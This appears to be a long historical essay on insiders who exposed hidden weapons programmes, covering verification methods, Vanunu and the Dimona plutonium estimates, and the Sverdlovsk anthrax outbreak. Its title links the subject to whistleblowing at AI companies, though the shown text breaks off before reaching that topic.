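# Insiders who exposed secret weapons programmes, and what they imply for whistleblower protection at AI companies

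## How a hidden weapons programme is found, and what an insider can add

A secret weapons programme is one that a government conceals or denies, because it has promised not to have one or because admitting to it would harm its interests. Other governments usually learn of such programmes in pieces, from satellite photographs, intercepted messages, trade records and inspections. Occasionally, someone who worked in one tells outsiders about it. Four people who did so between 1986 and 1995 provided much of what the public knows about nuclear weapons in Israel and biological weapons in the Soviet Union and Iraq. Their cases are worth reviewing partly because employees of AI companies who want to warn outsiders about confidential work now face a related choice.

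All four were insiders, people who knew a programme first-hand because they had worked in it or directed it. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, took photographs there and gave them to the *Sunday Times* of London in 1986. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme to officials there. Ken Alibek, born Kanatjan Alibekov, was deputy head of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that hid much of that programme, and left for the United States in 1992. Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein, had directed Iraq's weapons programmes before he fled to Jordan in August 1995, where United Nations inspectors questioned him.

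Pasechnik, Alibek and Kamel were defectors, insiders who leave a state's control and give what they know to another government, though Kamel fits the definition a little loosely because he also spoke to the UN. Vanunu was a whistleblower, an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to an authority, the press or the public without changing allegiance to a rival. An Israeli court disagreed and convicted him of treason and espionage. Either kind of insider can be wrong, so governments rely on debriefing, the long, structured questioning of an insider by officials or experts who test each claim. A whistleblower has to hope that a newspaper or a regulator will do the same.

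Foreign governments already suspected each programme before the four insiders came forward, so the measure of an insider's contribution is how far it moved those governments from suspecting a programme to knowing its size and purpose.

### What outsiders can see for themselves

Aerial and satellite photographs show the size of a site better than its purpose. *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958), the report of a group Melman led at Columbia University, asked whether inspectors could police a ban on major weapons. In its paper on aerial photography, Walter Levison estimated that a good camera could easily show whole factories and could pick out details a foot across, but he compared finding an underground missile site to looking for manhole covers from 50,000 feet. Satellites have improved enormously since then, but they still cannot photograph what is under a roof. *Arms Control Procedure*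 (Portnoy, 1971) pointed out that no satellite photograph could show whether a missile carried one warhead or several. Photographs can also mislead analysts about changes at a site. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts noticed more activity at suspected chemical plants, but some of the increase may have come from the satellites taking more pictures. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, argued in 1985 that satellite pictures and seismic records are at best useful for identifying suspicious activity, and that deciding whether a state has broken an agreement is far more subjective.

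Intercepted communications can reveal names, orders and movements, but people who expect eavesdroppers choose their words carefully. Soviet leaders referred to biological weapons as "special problems" even in their own top-level papers.

Spending and purchase records can also help reveal a hidden programme, but they usually provide little evidence. Jesse Burkhead, the budget specialist in Melman's group, estimated that even the United States government, with its relatively open accounts, could readily hide single allocations of up to $100 million. Purchases of electronics were also hard to link to weapons, because a missile's guidance computer used parts sold in any well-stocked radio shop. Biological weapons are harder still to detect this way, because a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine, or yeast for beer, can also grow anthrax. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*,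 a 1990s report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, concluded that export controls work poorly on steps in weapons-making that rely on widely available equipment and know-how. Trade records are most useful when someone adds up the orders and finds a quantity with no innocent explanation.

Instruments and samples work best on nuclear weapons. A test explosion shakes the ground, sends a sound wave through the air and may release radioactive debris. Jay Orear, a physicist in the Columbia group, calculated that stations within 300 miles of a blast would detect any bomb appreciably larger than the biggest conventional bombs of the Second World War. But the stations can't detect a programme that never tests a bomb. In biology, samples can mislead inspectors. Vincent Groupe, who wrote the group's paper on biological warfare, explained that laboratories almost always grow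 a highly virulent strain on a medium developed for that strain. An inspector who doesn't know the medium will fail to grow the organism, record a negative result and clear a laboratory that is making weapons.

Even a positive sample may not show that a plant is making weapons. The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the magazine of the American diplomats' association, gave the example of botulinum toxin, a poison that also has medical uses. Inspectors might establish that a plant was producing it, but in most cases they would lack the data to say whether the purpose was weapons or something peaceful. Melman's judgement that inspectors could monitor biological work by sampling laboratories and their staff now looks too hopeful. It was based on Groupe's view that a programme's scale would make it detectable, since mass production of dangerous organisms needs special safety equipment, large incinerators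 and guarded test ranges. The Soviet Union later put much of its programme inside an organisation that did some real civilian work, where visitors would expect to find large fermenters and trained microbiologists.

In an inspection, outside experts visit a site under a treaty, a resolution or an agreement to check what it is used for, but the host has usually had time to prepare. The Columbia group's strongest evidence on the limits of searching came from Palestine under British rule, where the Jewish underground army made mortars, grenades and small arms in a network of workshops. The British had soldiers, police, roadblocks and house-to-house searches in a small country, yet they found no more than one per cent of the illegal arms. The underground hid one workshop in a leather tannery, where the smell kept officers from going in. Melman noted that the British at least suspected that a production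 system existed, and that this was not necessarily enough to prove a case.

Human sources can fill this gap. Someone who works in a plant may know what the product is for, which no photograph or sample records, as well as how much of it there is and where the rest went. How much an insider knows depends on the job. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept most of its workers ignorant of what they were making, and ordinary factories often do the same. A technician can describe the halls he worked in, while a director can describe the plan and the budget but may never have touched the equipment. Insiders can also be mistaken or lie, and governments sometimes have little other evidence to check their claims against.

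### Three sets of rules

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, lets five states have nuclear weapons and bars all other members from acquiring them. Those other members must accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). By 2017, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, 172 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and 124 had added a protocol that requires fuller reporting and gives inspectors more access. Israel never joined the treaty, so nothing it built at Dimona violated it, and the IAEA had no general right to inspect the country's nuclear sites.

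The Soviet Union, by contrast, had promised not to make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, and the Soviet government was one of its three official depositaries, the states that keep the treaty's documents. The Office of Technology Assessment counted some 130 member countries by the early 1990s. The ban covers germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful uses, so a flask that is legal in one building may be illegal in the next, depending on its purpose. The Convention has no inspection system. Britain's draft had included a means of verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

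Iraq faced the strictest rules of the three. Security Council resolution 687, adopted in April 1991 after the Gulf War, required it to declare all its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let international inspectors supervise their destruction. An incomplete declaration was therefore a violation in itself. The resolution set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to carry out the inspections and gave the nuclear inspections to the IAEA. Oil sanctions would stay until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied. Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, and had run a secret enrichment effort while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

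Nearly everything that follows a disclosure depends on whether the hidden activity breaks a rule. Where a rule exists, other states have grounds to demand an explanation, and an insider can say that he is reporting a breach and not merely giving away a secret. Concealment also becomes evidence, because a state would have to explain why it hid permitted work. Where no rule exists, the only law that clearly applies may be the one that punishes the insider for talking, as in Vanunu's case. Pasechnik and Alibek reported a plain violation of a treaty their government had helped to write, but the treaty gave them no office to report it to.

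### A legal duty to report

Lewis Bohn, at the research organisation RAND, and Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer, had seen that last problem decades earlier. In the late 1950s, each proposed that ordinary citizens should report their own governments' breaches of disarmament treaties. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) summed up the principle as looking for violations "in people, not in places".

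Melman reached this conclusion by estimating the labour required. An intercontinental missile cost about $2 million to make, or 400,000 hours of labour at $5 an hour. At 2,000 working hours a year, the 200 to 400 missiles needed to devastate a large country would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years. No government could do that without thousands of people, and a single defection would expose the effort. He had also concluded, from Palestine and from Germany's secret rearmament in the 1920s, that clandestine production succeeds when much of the population shields it. So he wanted the treaty to oblige citizens to report violations to an international inspectorate, which would explain the agreement to them on radio and television and protect anyone who came forward, if necessary by helping them to leave the country. Reports would travel by ordinary post, and the inspectorate would keep mailing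 itself test letters from all over the country to detect interference.

Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, two American lawyers, drafted a revision of the UN Charter under which anyone with information about a violation "shall immediately report" it. The General Assembly would arrange rewards and asylum, and no nation could penalise anyone who reported. Bohn wanted every member state to make it a crime to keep a violation secret from the inspectors. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars, which the accused government would pay and would get back if the information proved false. *Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993) quotes or summarises all three schemes. Rotblat was a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project.

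A 1958 poll in six countries, which Melman's group commissioned, found that majorities in each favoured making it a duty to report secret weapons work, from 54 per cent in Britain to 86 per cent in West Germany. Between 50 per cent (Britain) and 83 per cent (Japan) said that they would report such work themselves. Scientists and engineers were keener, at 84 per cent against 69 per cent for everyone else, although they made up only about 1.5 per cent of the samples. The figures deserve less weight than their admirers gave them. As Portnoy noticed, the question asked about "someone" in the country making forbidden weapons, and it is unclear how many people took that to include their own government. People willing to report a gang might not be willing to report their ministry of defence.

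Critics at the time concentrated on closed states. Melman largely conceded the point, accepting that if Soviet citizens could not dissent without fear of serious reprisal, inspection there would have to rely almost entirely on the inspectors. Portnoy listed the other difficulties. Both superpowers had secrecy laws with severe penalties, and repealing them would not stop informal punishment or ostracism. It was hard to see how informants could collect a reward or use a right to emigrate if their government was determined to stop them. People who get contradictory orders from the law and from their superiors tend to do nothing. Workers on a secret project might not know what they were building, and a state planning to cheat could overwhelm the inspectorate with false reports.

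Some of these objections had answers. In 1960 a scientist asked Nikita Khrushchev whether he would turn the whole population into an inspection force, and he said he was ready to sign such a proposal "at any time". The offer was never taken up, and it was worth little because his government could decide afterwards who had reported correctly. To deal with false reports, Portnoy proposed a filter modelled on the European Commission of Human Rights, which had received over 4,600 applications since 1953, rejected about 95 per cent without involving the government concerned, and sent only some 18 cases on to a higher body. In his version a rival power would check each report against its own intelligence before confronting anyone. That would screen out baseless reports, but it would also give every report to an adversary, and he recommended the scheme only as a supplement to conventional checks.

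Rotblat revived the idea after the Cold War under the name "societal verification", for a future treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. Besides reporting by citizens, he wanted scientists to keep watch in an organised way. They could keep a register of colleagues and notice when someone stopped publishing or changed jobs, or when a laboratory hired more young physicists than its stated work could need. His hard case was Iraq. He argued that if Saddam Hussein refused to sign, he would give himself away and face sanctions, and if he signed, he would have to allow monitoring offices that Iraqis could go to. The second half of that argument is weak. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and continued its biological weapons programme, and an office in Baghdad would have helped only those Iraqis who could reach it unobserved and get their families out. Rotblat knew the risks of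 reporting, and he listed Vanunu among people whom states had punished for putting conscience above national law.

He was also surprised that no treaty had yet included a duty to report. Neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the Biological Weapons Convention has one, and resolution 687 gave Iraqis no right to report. Officials and researchers have since adopted the term "societal verification" more than the duty itself. The 2012 US State Department speech *New Partnerships for Combating the Threat of Weapons of Mass Destruction* credited Rotblat with the concept, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* based its version on commercial satellite images, social media and outside experts. Bansak (2012) had reservations about all of these methods, including formal whistle-blowing systems. *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms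 Control* (Al-Sayed, 2022) examined the impression that more transparency would almost surely make the world safe from treaty violations. Having more people study satellite images does help to find buildings, but it does not resolve the old difficulty with biological work, because what goes on inside a building, and why, is still known mainly to the people who work there.

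## Dimona, 1958–1986: the visits by American scientists and Vanunu's photographs

Israel's nuclear centre is near Dimona in the Negev desert. France secretly agreed in 1957 to supply its reactor, and construction began the following year. Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*, which draws on declassified American papers, reports that the agreement also included a large underground plant for separating plutonium. Very few people in either country knew about this plant. A reactor turns a small part of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel until workers dissolve the fuel and extract the plutonium chemically. Israel could plausibly call a reactor on its own a research tool, but it had no such explanation for a large separation plant, so it took great care to hide it.

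### The American visits

An American reconnaissance aircraft photographed the reactor's dome in 1960, according to MERIP, a research group on the Middle East. Israeli officials had been calling the site a textile factory. On 22 December the prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, told parliament that it was a research reactor for industry, agriculture, health and science. Officials in Washington complained of a "clearly apparent lack of candor", according to records quoted in *Israeli Cover Stories about the Dimona Reactor Dismayed Top Level Officials* (Cohen and Burr, 2015). Observers in Israel also had reason for doubt, because six of the seven members of the country's Atomic Energy Commission had resigned in 1957, probably in protest at a weapons programme.

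American intelligence came close to the truth in the first weeks. On 2 December 1960 a joint committee of the intelligence agencies wrote that the project included a "plutonium separation plant", without explaining how it knew. Six days later the CIA judged that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the site, but it did not rule out research and electric power as other purposes. For reasons historians still don't know, later American estimates dropped the finding about the plant, and until at least 1967 they described the plant as something Israel had yet to decide on.

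President Kennedy wanted American scientists to inspect the reactor at Dimona. In 1963 he warned Ben-Gurion and then his successor, Levi Eshkol, that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information about it. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, later published the letters. Kennedy's officials had already listed their requirements in a paper that appears in Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*. They asked for a visit before the reactor started, because parts of it would be inaccessible afterwards, and then for visits every six months, with enough time and with access to every part of the complex, including any separation plant elsewhere. Eshkol agreed only to "periodic visits". Americans visited eight times between 1961 and 1969.

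The visit of January 1964 lasted about 11 hours. The visitors reported that they believed they had inspected every significant facility, and that Israel would need two or three years to make a bomb because it would first have to build a separation plant. Ben-Gurion had told Kennedy in 1961 that Israel planned a small pilot separation plant. During the visit, the Israelis said that they had postponed it indefinitely and showed the visitors the space where it would have stood.

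Cohen and Burr (2021), in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses*, describe how Israel limited an American visit to Dimona in January 1965. Eshkol had tried to put off the visit until after an election in November 1965. American analysts calculated that in two years without a visit the reactor could make 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for up to two test devices. The State Department therefore asked for two days on the site, full access, the reactor's operating records, independent measurements and the right to locate any plutonium. Eshkol refused. He said the Americans had to come as "invited guests", not inspectors, and Washington did not press him. On Saturday 30 January 1965 three experts spent ten hours at Dimona, and their hosts ended the tour before they had seen inside every building. The experts still called the visit a "satisfactory basis" for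 judging the site, and reported that a weapons programme was not a near-term possibility.

Israel finished the separation plant that same year and began making weapons-grade plutonium in 1966. The plant had six floors below ground, under a small building that seemed little used. Before each visit, the staff at Dimona spent weeks disguising parts of the site. Manes Pratt, the director, told the 1965 team that the spent fuel would probably go back to France, but none of it did. The 1966 team, unaware that the plant was beneath the site they were inspecting, conceded a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about three kilograms of plutonium, and recommended that American intelligence watch the whole country for a hidden plant.

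Informants described Dimona more accurately than the visiting scientists did. On 9 March 1967 Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, reported that sources in Tel Aviv said Israel had, or was about to complete, a reprocessing plant at Dimona and was running the reactor at full capacity for weapons. They added that Israel could assemble a bomb in six to eight weeks. Hughes doubted this last claim and asked the next visiting team to try to settle the others. That team came in late April and stated flatly that Dimona had no reprocessing plant, finished or under construction. About a month later, as war with Egypt approached, Israel secretly assembled two or three nuclear devices. It is unclear whether the April team had read Hughes's memorandum.

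The American scientists were competent, but they had agreed to conditions under which even a careful expert would probably have missed the plant. They visited for one day a year, saw only what their hosts chose to show them, took no measurements of their own, and already believed that the plant did not exist.

### What was known by 1985

By the time the visits ended in 1969, the CIA had concluded that Israel could make nuclear weapons. President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached a secret understanding that year, and American presidents have since avoided acknowledging the Israeli bomb. In a 1974 estimate, *Prospects for Further Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, American intelligence agencies said they believed Israel had already produced nuclear weapons. They cited its uranium purchases, some of them clandestine, and an expensive missile that made little sense with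 a conventional warhead. The judgement became public in 1978.

Other evidence gradually became public. Israel had reportedly diverted a shipment of 200 tons of processed uranium ore in 1968, and SIPRI reported in 1979 that Israel had built a pilot separation plant to a French design. In 1982 the French journalist Pierre Péan described France's help with the reactor and the plant. In a poll about a decade before Vanunu spoke, 62 per cent of Israelis polled were convinced that their country had the bomb, and 77 per cent thought that it should.

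CIA analysts reportedly told a congressional committee in 1981 that Israel had 10 to 20 nuclear weapons. In 1985 Leonard Spector, an American expert on the spread of nuclear weapons, put the number at 20 to 25, with one or two more added in the past year, all roughly the size of the Nagasaki bomb. The people who made these estimates did not know how fast the separation plant worked or how powerful the reactor had become. The public estimates also left out Dimona's work on lithium and tritium. A little tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, lets a designer get a much larger explosion from the same plutonium. Lithium is the raw material for tritium and the main fuel of a hydrogen bomb.

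### Vanunu and the *Sunday Times*

Mordechai Vanunu was born in Morocco in 1954, moved to Israel as a child and served in the army. He answered an advertisement for technicians and started work at Dimona in November 1976. He worked in the control room and process areas of the underground plant, which the staff called Machon 2 (*machon* means "institute"), often on a night shift from 11.30 pm to 8 am. In his spare time he studied philosophy at the university in Beersheba, where he became friendly with Arab students and his politics moved to the left. Dimona's security officers questioned him about this.

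Vanunu's employers put him on a list of people to lay off, and he left in October 1985. In its summary of the affair, the Supreme Court of Israel (2004) said that about two years before leaving, he had decided to collect secrets for publication. It said that on night shifts he entered departments he had no right to enter and photographed documents there. On two consecutive nights in September 1985 he took about sixty colour photographs inside the plant, showing control panels, equipment and models of bomb components.

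Vanunu left Israel in January 1986, travelled through Asia and reached Sydney, where he converted to Christianity. A journalist he met there put him in touch with Peter Hounam, an investigative reporter on the *Sunday Times*, who flew out and questioned him for nearly two weeks. Hounam later recalled in Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu* that he was careful and open about what he, as a technician, did not know. Vanunu said that the number of weapons had alarmed him, as had the start of tritium and lithium production, which he took as a sign of hydrogen and neutron bombs.

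The two men flew to London in September, and the newspaper spent almost three more weeks questioning Vanunu. It could not visit Dimona, so it invited Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at the British weapons laboratory at Aldermaston and had directed SIPRI, to interview him and look for scientific flaws in his story. Barnaby found none, and thought the exact flow rates Vanunu quoted for liquid in the plant confirmed how much plutonium it was making. In the United States, Theodore Taylor, a former bomb designer who had run the Pentagon's nuclear tests, studied the photographs and a transcript. He said that Israel had been a full nuclear weapons state for at least a decade and that its programme was "considerably more advanced" than any previous report he knew of had indicated. Several scientists in Britain's nuclear industry, speaking on condition that the paper did not name them, agreed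 with Barnaby and Taylor. Israel's embassy, asked for comment, confirmed that Vanunu had worked at Dimona.

These were good tests of whether he had worked where he said, and whether the processes he described would work. They were weaker tests of quantities, because an honest technician can report a flow rate correctly and still misunderstand where the material came from.

The editors had a particular reason to worry about a hoax, since in 1983 the *Sunday Times* had published extracts from forged diaries attributed to Adolf Hitler. On 30 September, days before publication, Vanunu vanished. Hounam's *Mordechai Vanunu* describes the editorial conference of Saturday 4 October, where several department heads wanted to delay or kill the story. Peter Jenkins, the senior political columnist, was sure that it was untrue. Hounam argued that the disappearance made the story stronger because Israel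 had probably kidnapped his witness, though a hoaxer about to be caught might also have run away. The editor, Andrew Neil, decided to print, and as the meeting broke up the managing editor muttered that this would be "Andrew's Hitler Diaries".

Vanunu lost his freedom because the *Sunday Times* took time to check his story. He grew impatient and approached a rival paper, the *Sunday Mirror*, whose owner, Robert Maxwell, allegedly tipped off Israeli intelligence. Briggs, in *Mordechai Vanunu*, called the approach disastrous. But if the *Sunday Times* had published in the first week, it would have had less to report about the plant and a much weaker answer to anyone who called the story a fake.

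A week after publication, Francis Perrin, who had headed France's atomic energy commission from 1951 to 1970, confirmed to the *Sunday Times* that France had built the underground plutonium plant as well as the reactor. He was a far more senior insider than Vanunu, but he could not say what the plant had produced in the 1980s.

### From kilograms to warheads

*Revealed* (Hounam, 1986), published on 5 October, reported that Israel had between 100 and 200 nuclear weapons, up to ten times what outsiders had estimated. The calculation behind the 100 to 200 figure is simple enough to redo.

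The amount of plutonium a reactor makes depends mainly on the heat it produces, measured in megawatt-days (one megawatt sustained for a day). A reactor like Dimona's makes about 0.9 gram of plutonium per megawatt-day. At its official power of 26 megawatts, it would produce 7,800 megawatt-days of heat in 300 days, or about 7 kilograms of plutonium a year. The article said that Israel had expanded the reactor, probably to 150 megawatts, which would produce 45,000 megawatt-days and about 40 kilograms of plutonium over the same period.

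The article also said that 40 kilograms was enough for ten bombs, or 4 kilograms each. At 40 kilograms a year, ten years of production yields 400 kilograms, enough for 100 weapons, and twenty years yields 800 kilograms, enough for 200. At the reactor's official power, twenty years would have produced only 140 kilograms. That is enough for about 23 weapons at roughly 6 kilograms each, the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, and is close to Spector's figure. The old and new estimates therefore differed largely because of the production rate, for which Vanunu was the only public witness.

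Vanunu's evidence for that rate was uneven. He said that the plant made nine metal "buttons" of plutonium a week, each weighing 130 grams, during the eight months of the year when it ran, which comes to about 40 kilograms. But he also said that the standard flow through the plant's Unit 14 was 20.9 litres an hour, with up to 0.175 gram of plutonium in each litre. Running day and night for 242 days, the unit would process at most about 21 kilograms at that flow. He also mentioned flows of up to 35 litres an hour, which would raise the maximum to about 36 kilograms.

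The figure of 150 megawatts does not help to choose between them, because nobody measured it. Barnaby later attributed to Vanunu a statement that the power had risen "presumably to about 150". Glaser and Miller, in *Estimating Plutonium Production at Israel's Dimona Reactor*, worked backwards from 36 kilograms of plutonium and 270 days of operation a year and got about 140 megawatts. They also noted that the two cooling towers look the same in satellite pictures taken since the 1970s, which is awkward for the claim that the power rose, though Israel could have changed the equipment inside them. Hounam's article attributed the lack of visible change to "an ingenious cooling system".

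Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021) made the most thorough attempt to settle the matter in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, which simulated the reactor's core on a computer. For the original design they used the report of the American visit in May 1961, which recorded uranium fuel rods 3.56 centimetres across and implied a core of about 8.5 tons of uranium. (It is unclear whether the visitors measured anything or only wrote down what Pratt told them.) For the later design they used Vanunu's testimony. He had said that the rods were two inches thick, which nearly doubles the uranium in the core, to about 17 tons. He had also said that the dissolved fuel contained about 0.39 gram of plutonium per kilogram of uranium, and that fuel stayed in the reactor for three months. To produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, the plant would have had to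 process 51.3 tons of uranium, or 17.1 tons per load at three loads a year. The two estimates of the core's size would be unlikely to agree so closely if Vanunu had invented his numbers or remembered them badly.

So they settled on 20 kilograms of plutonium a year for Vanunu's time, half the newspaper's figure. The reactor would have needed to run at about 86 megawatts to produce it, because the lithium in the core absorbs some neutrons that would otherwise make plutonium. They suggested that the button count was too high because some buttons contained old plutonium, which Israel was recycling from earlier weapons into new designs without Vanunu's knowledge. This is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it. They also assumed, without checking, that the reactor could get rid of 86 megawatts of heat.

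| Basis | Plutonium a year | Total by 1986 | Weapons at 4 kg each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official power of 26 MW, for 20 years | 7 kg | 140 kg | 35 |
| Hounam: 150 MW, for 10 to 20 years | 40 kg | 400 to 800 kg | 100 to 200 |
| Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin: 39 MW, rising to 71 and then 86 | 10 kg until 1970, then 20 kg | 390 kg | about 98 |

This revision supports the bottom of the newspaper's range but not the top. Even the bottom is more of an upper limit, because 390 kilograms at 5 kilograms a weapon is enough for only 78, and stored plutonium may not all have been made into warheads. The top was always less well supported, because it assumed that the plant had run at its 1980s rate since the mid-1960s, including a decade before Vanunu arrived. The 2021 study estimated that total plutonium production by the end of 2020 was 830 kilograms, give or take 100, which would be enough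 for 150 to 190 weapons. Independent estimates of the actual arsenal were about 80 to 85. The two physicists inferred that Israel had long had all the plutonium it wanted and was running the reactor mainly for tritium.

Vanunu's account of the lithium and tritium work has held up, but how much tritium Dimona made is far less certain. He said that a pilot plant opened in 1977 to raise the share of lithium-6 from the natural 7.5 per cent to 85 per cent, and that staff put rods of the enriched lithium into the reactor to make tritium. The 2021 study calculated an output of about 56 grams a year, and noted that an arsenal of 100 warheads with 10 grams in each would lose about 55 grams a year to radioactive decay. The match is less impressive than it looks, because Glaser and Miller had earlier estimated an output of up to 20 grams a year and found that this also met Israel's needs, assuming fewer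 weapons with less tritium in each.

Vanunu's evidence was weaker for the parts of Dimona where he had not worked. He said that Israel was enriching uranium there with centrifuges and lasers, but he had no access to those areas and could give no details. The article's claim that Israel had "almost certainly" begun making hydrogen bombs was an inference from the materials and models in his photographs.

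### Abduction, trial and the restrictions since

In Leicester Square, Vanunu met a woman who called herself Cindy and said she was an American tourist, but she was an agent of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. According to Hounam, her superiors had orders not to act in London, because they did not want to damage relations with Margaret Thatcher's government. She persuaded Vanunu to fly to Rome with her on 30 September 1986. Two men overpowered him in an apartment there, handcuffed him and injected him with a sedative, and Mossad took him by sea to Israel. He was already a prisoner when the story appeared. Israel kept silent about his whereabouts until international publicity made it difficult to continue. On the way from a court hearing, he pressed his hand to the vehicle's window so that photographers could read the details of the kidnapping, which he had written on his palm.

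The Jerusalem District Court tried Vanunu behind closed doors. On 27 March 1988 it sentenced him to 18 years for aiding the enemy in its war against Israel and for collecting and passing on secret information with intent to harm the state's security. He spent more than 11 years in solitary confinement, the first two and a half in a cell with no natural light and a lamp that was always on. He lost his appeal, was refused parole, and left prison on 21 April 2004.

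Two days before Vanunu's release, the government issued orders barring him from leaving Israel, entering foreign embassies, communicating with foreigners or going within 500 metres of a border crossing, port or airport without permission. He asked the Supreme Court to cancel them. His lawyers argued that he had told the newspaper everything in 1986 and had learned nothing since, and Barnaby supported them in writing. The state produced notebooks from his cell in which he had reconstructed the plant from memory, with scores of diagrams, and translated the text into English. His lawyers said he had been exercising his mind in isolation. The judges did not believe this. They heard the state's experts without Vanunu or his lawyers present and ruled that the notebooks contained unpublished secrets. That evidence is closed, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the secrets were.

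The Israeli government has repeatedly renewed its restrictions on Vanunu. +972 Magazine's *Israel renews restrictions on nuclear whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu* reported that he has gone back to prison for breaches that include talking to foreign journalists, and that Israel refused him permission to speak in the British Parliament after 54 of its members had invited him. Amnesty International (2014) reported his lawyers' argument that his information was by then public and about 30 years old. Amnesty International (2021) again called the orders arbitrary and contrary to international law. A court turned down another request to lift them in 2022, according to the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet's *İsrail'in çöldeki nükleer silahlarını 37 yıl önce Vanunu ifşa etti*. There has been no public sign since then that the government has let him leave the country. On the fortieth anniversary of the kidnapping,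 the Russian outlet Ukraina.ru's *Радиоактивный сор из избы. К 40-летию похищения Мордехая Вануну* (2026) described Israeli opinion of him as still divided, with his opponents in the majority.

### Traitor or whistleblower

The Israeli case against Vanunu is stronger than his supporters usually acknowledge. He had signed an undertaking to keep the secrets he learned, and he went looking for more in departments where he had no legitimate reason to be. He gave the secrets to foreigners when most of Israel's neighbours were formally its enemies. In letters from prison he promised to publish everything he knew as soon as he was free, wrote that he would be willing to work for foreign espionage agencies, and said that anyone who wanted an exclusive interview would have to pay a million dollars. Glickman's *High Court rejects Vanunu's petition* reports that the judges in a later case wrote that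 he "cannot be trusted".

The letters are relevant to the danger he might have posed after 2004, but they are poor evidence of his intentions in 1986, because he wrote them after more than a decade in prison, most of it in solitary confinement. He took his material to a newspaper and did not sell or offer it to a hostile government, as Hounam told the court, and nobody has shown that he changed allegiance. Because he had dealt only with journalists, his conviction for aiding the enemy implied that telling the public was the same as telling Israel's enemies. Joseph Rotblat called him "a sincere whistle-blower" (quoted in Lewis, 2004, *Mordechai Vanunu, Israel and the Bomb*). He was one in the usual sense, although he broke the law and probably disclosed more technical detail than a policy debate needed. The *Sunday Times* probably would not have believed him without that detail.

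Vanunu could not lawfully take his concern to anyone in authority. The programme broke no Israeli law, so he had no offence to report. During Dimona's construction, the government had kept even members of parliament away from the site and had told some cabinet ministers only the broad outlines. Hounam believed anything Vanunu tried inside Israel would have led to his arrest. Vanunu had no international body to turn to either, because Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A discreet approach to a sympathetic member of parliament might have gone better, but that person would have had no right to the information and no safe way of using it.

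For much the same reasons, the disclosure changed Israeli policy very little. The government continued to neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons, and the United States did not want an answer. An open admission might have triggered the Symington Amendment, which restricts American aid to countries that acquire nuclear technology illicitly, and Israel was the largest recipient of American military aid. The Israeli public had mostly assumed that the bomb existed and approved of it. Hounam told the court that the disclosures had arguably made Israel stronger, since its enemies now had more to fear. The reactor was still running in February 2021, when satellite pictures showed steam rising from the site. In November 2023 an Israeli minister, Amihai Eliyahu, said publicly that dropping a nuclear bomb on Gaza should be considered. Bianet's *Vanunu'yu hatırlama zamanı…*, a Turkish column,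 recalls that the government suspended Eliyahu for a time.

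## The Soviet biological programme, 1972–1999: Pasechnik, the inspections and Alibek

The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspectors, and Western governments got their first strong clue to the Soviet programme from an accident.

### Sverdlovsk and the doubters

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, began falling ill with anthrax, a bacterial disease that humans usually catch from livestock. Sixty-eight of them died. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten tainted meat. The army had a microbiology institute in the city, at a base called Compound 19. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the army did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened. Doctors might have saved more patients if they had known.

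British and West German newspapers reported the outbreak that autumn. American analysts then went back to satellite photographs and intercepted messages from the spring. They found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, according to a collection of papers published by the National Security Archive. The analysts had held this evidence for months, apparently without seeing anything unusual in it.

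Informants provided the medical details. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) summarises a Defense Intelligence Agency report of March 1980 that drew on four Soviet sources. The most useful was a physician who had talked to colleagues treating the patients. The patients' symptoms did not fit infected meat or infection through a cut, which left inhaled spores as the explanation. The sources also said that an epidemiologist had given hospital doctors the infected-meat story about ten days after the accident, that the authorities let nobody attend the funerals, and that workers had bulldozed or resurfaced large parts of the base. The sources were probably less reliable on the cause of the accident. They described a loud bang at the base a few days before the first deaths, whereas later accounts blame a ventilation filter that nobody had replaced.

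American agencies disagreed about what this proved. In early 1980 their joint committee on weapons saw a "high probability" that an active biological weapons programme still existed at Compound 19. The State Department dissented. In a secret *Intelligence Assessment*, which it later published, its analysts accepted that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but found too little evidence that the base was currently producing any. Since the Convention also bans stockpiles, even this more cautious view implied a violation.

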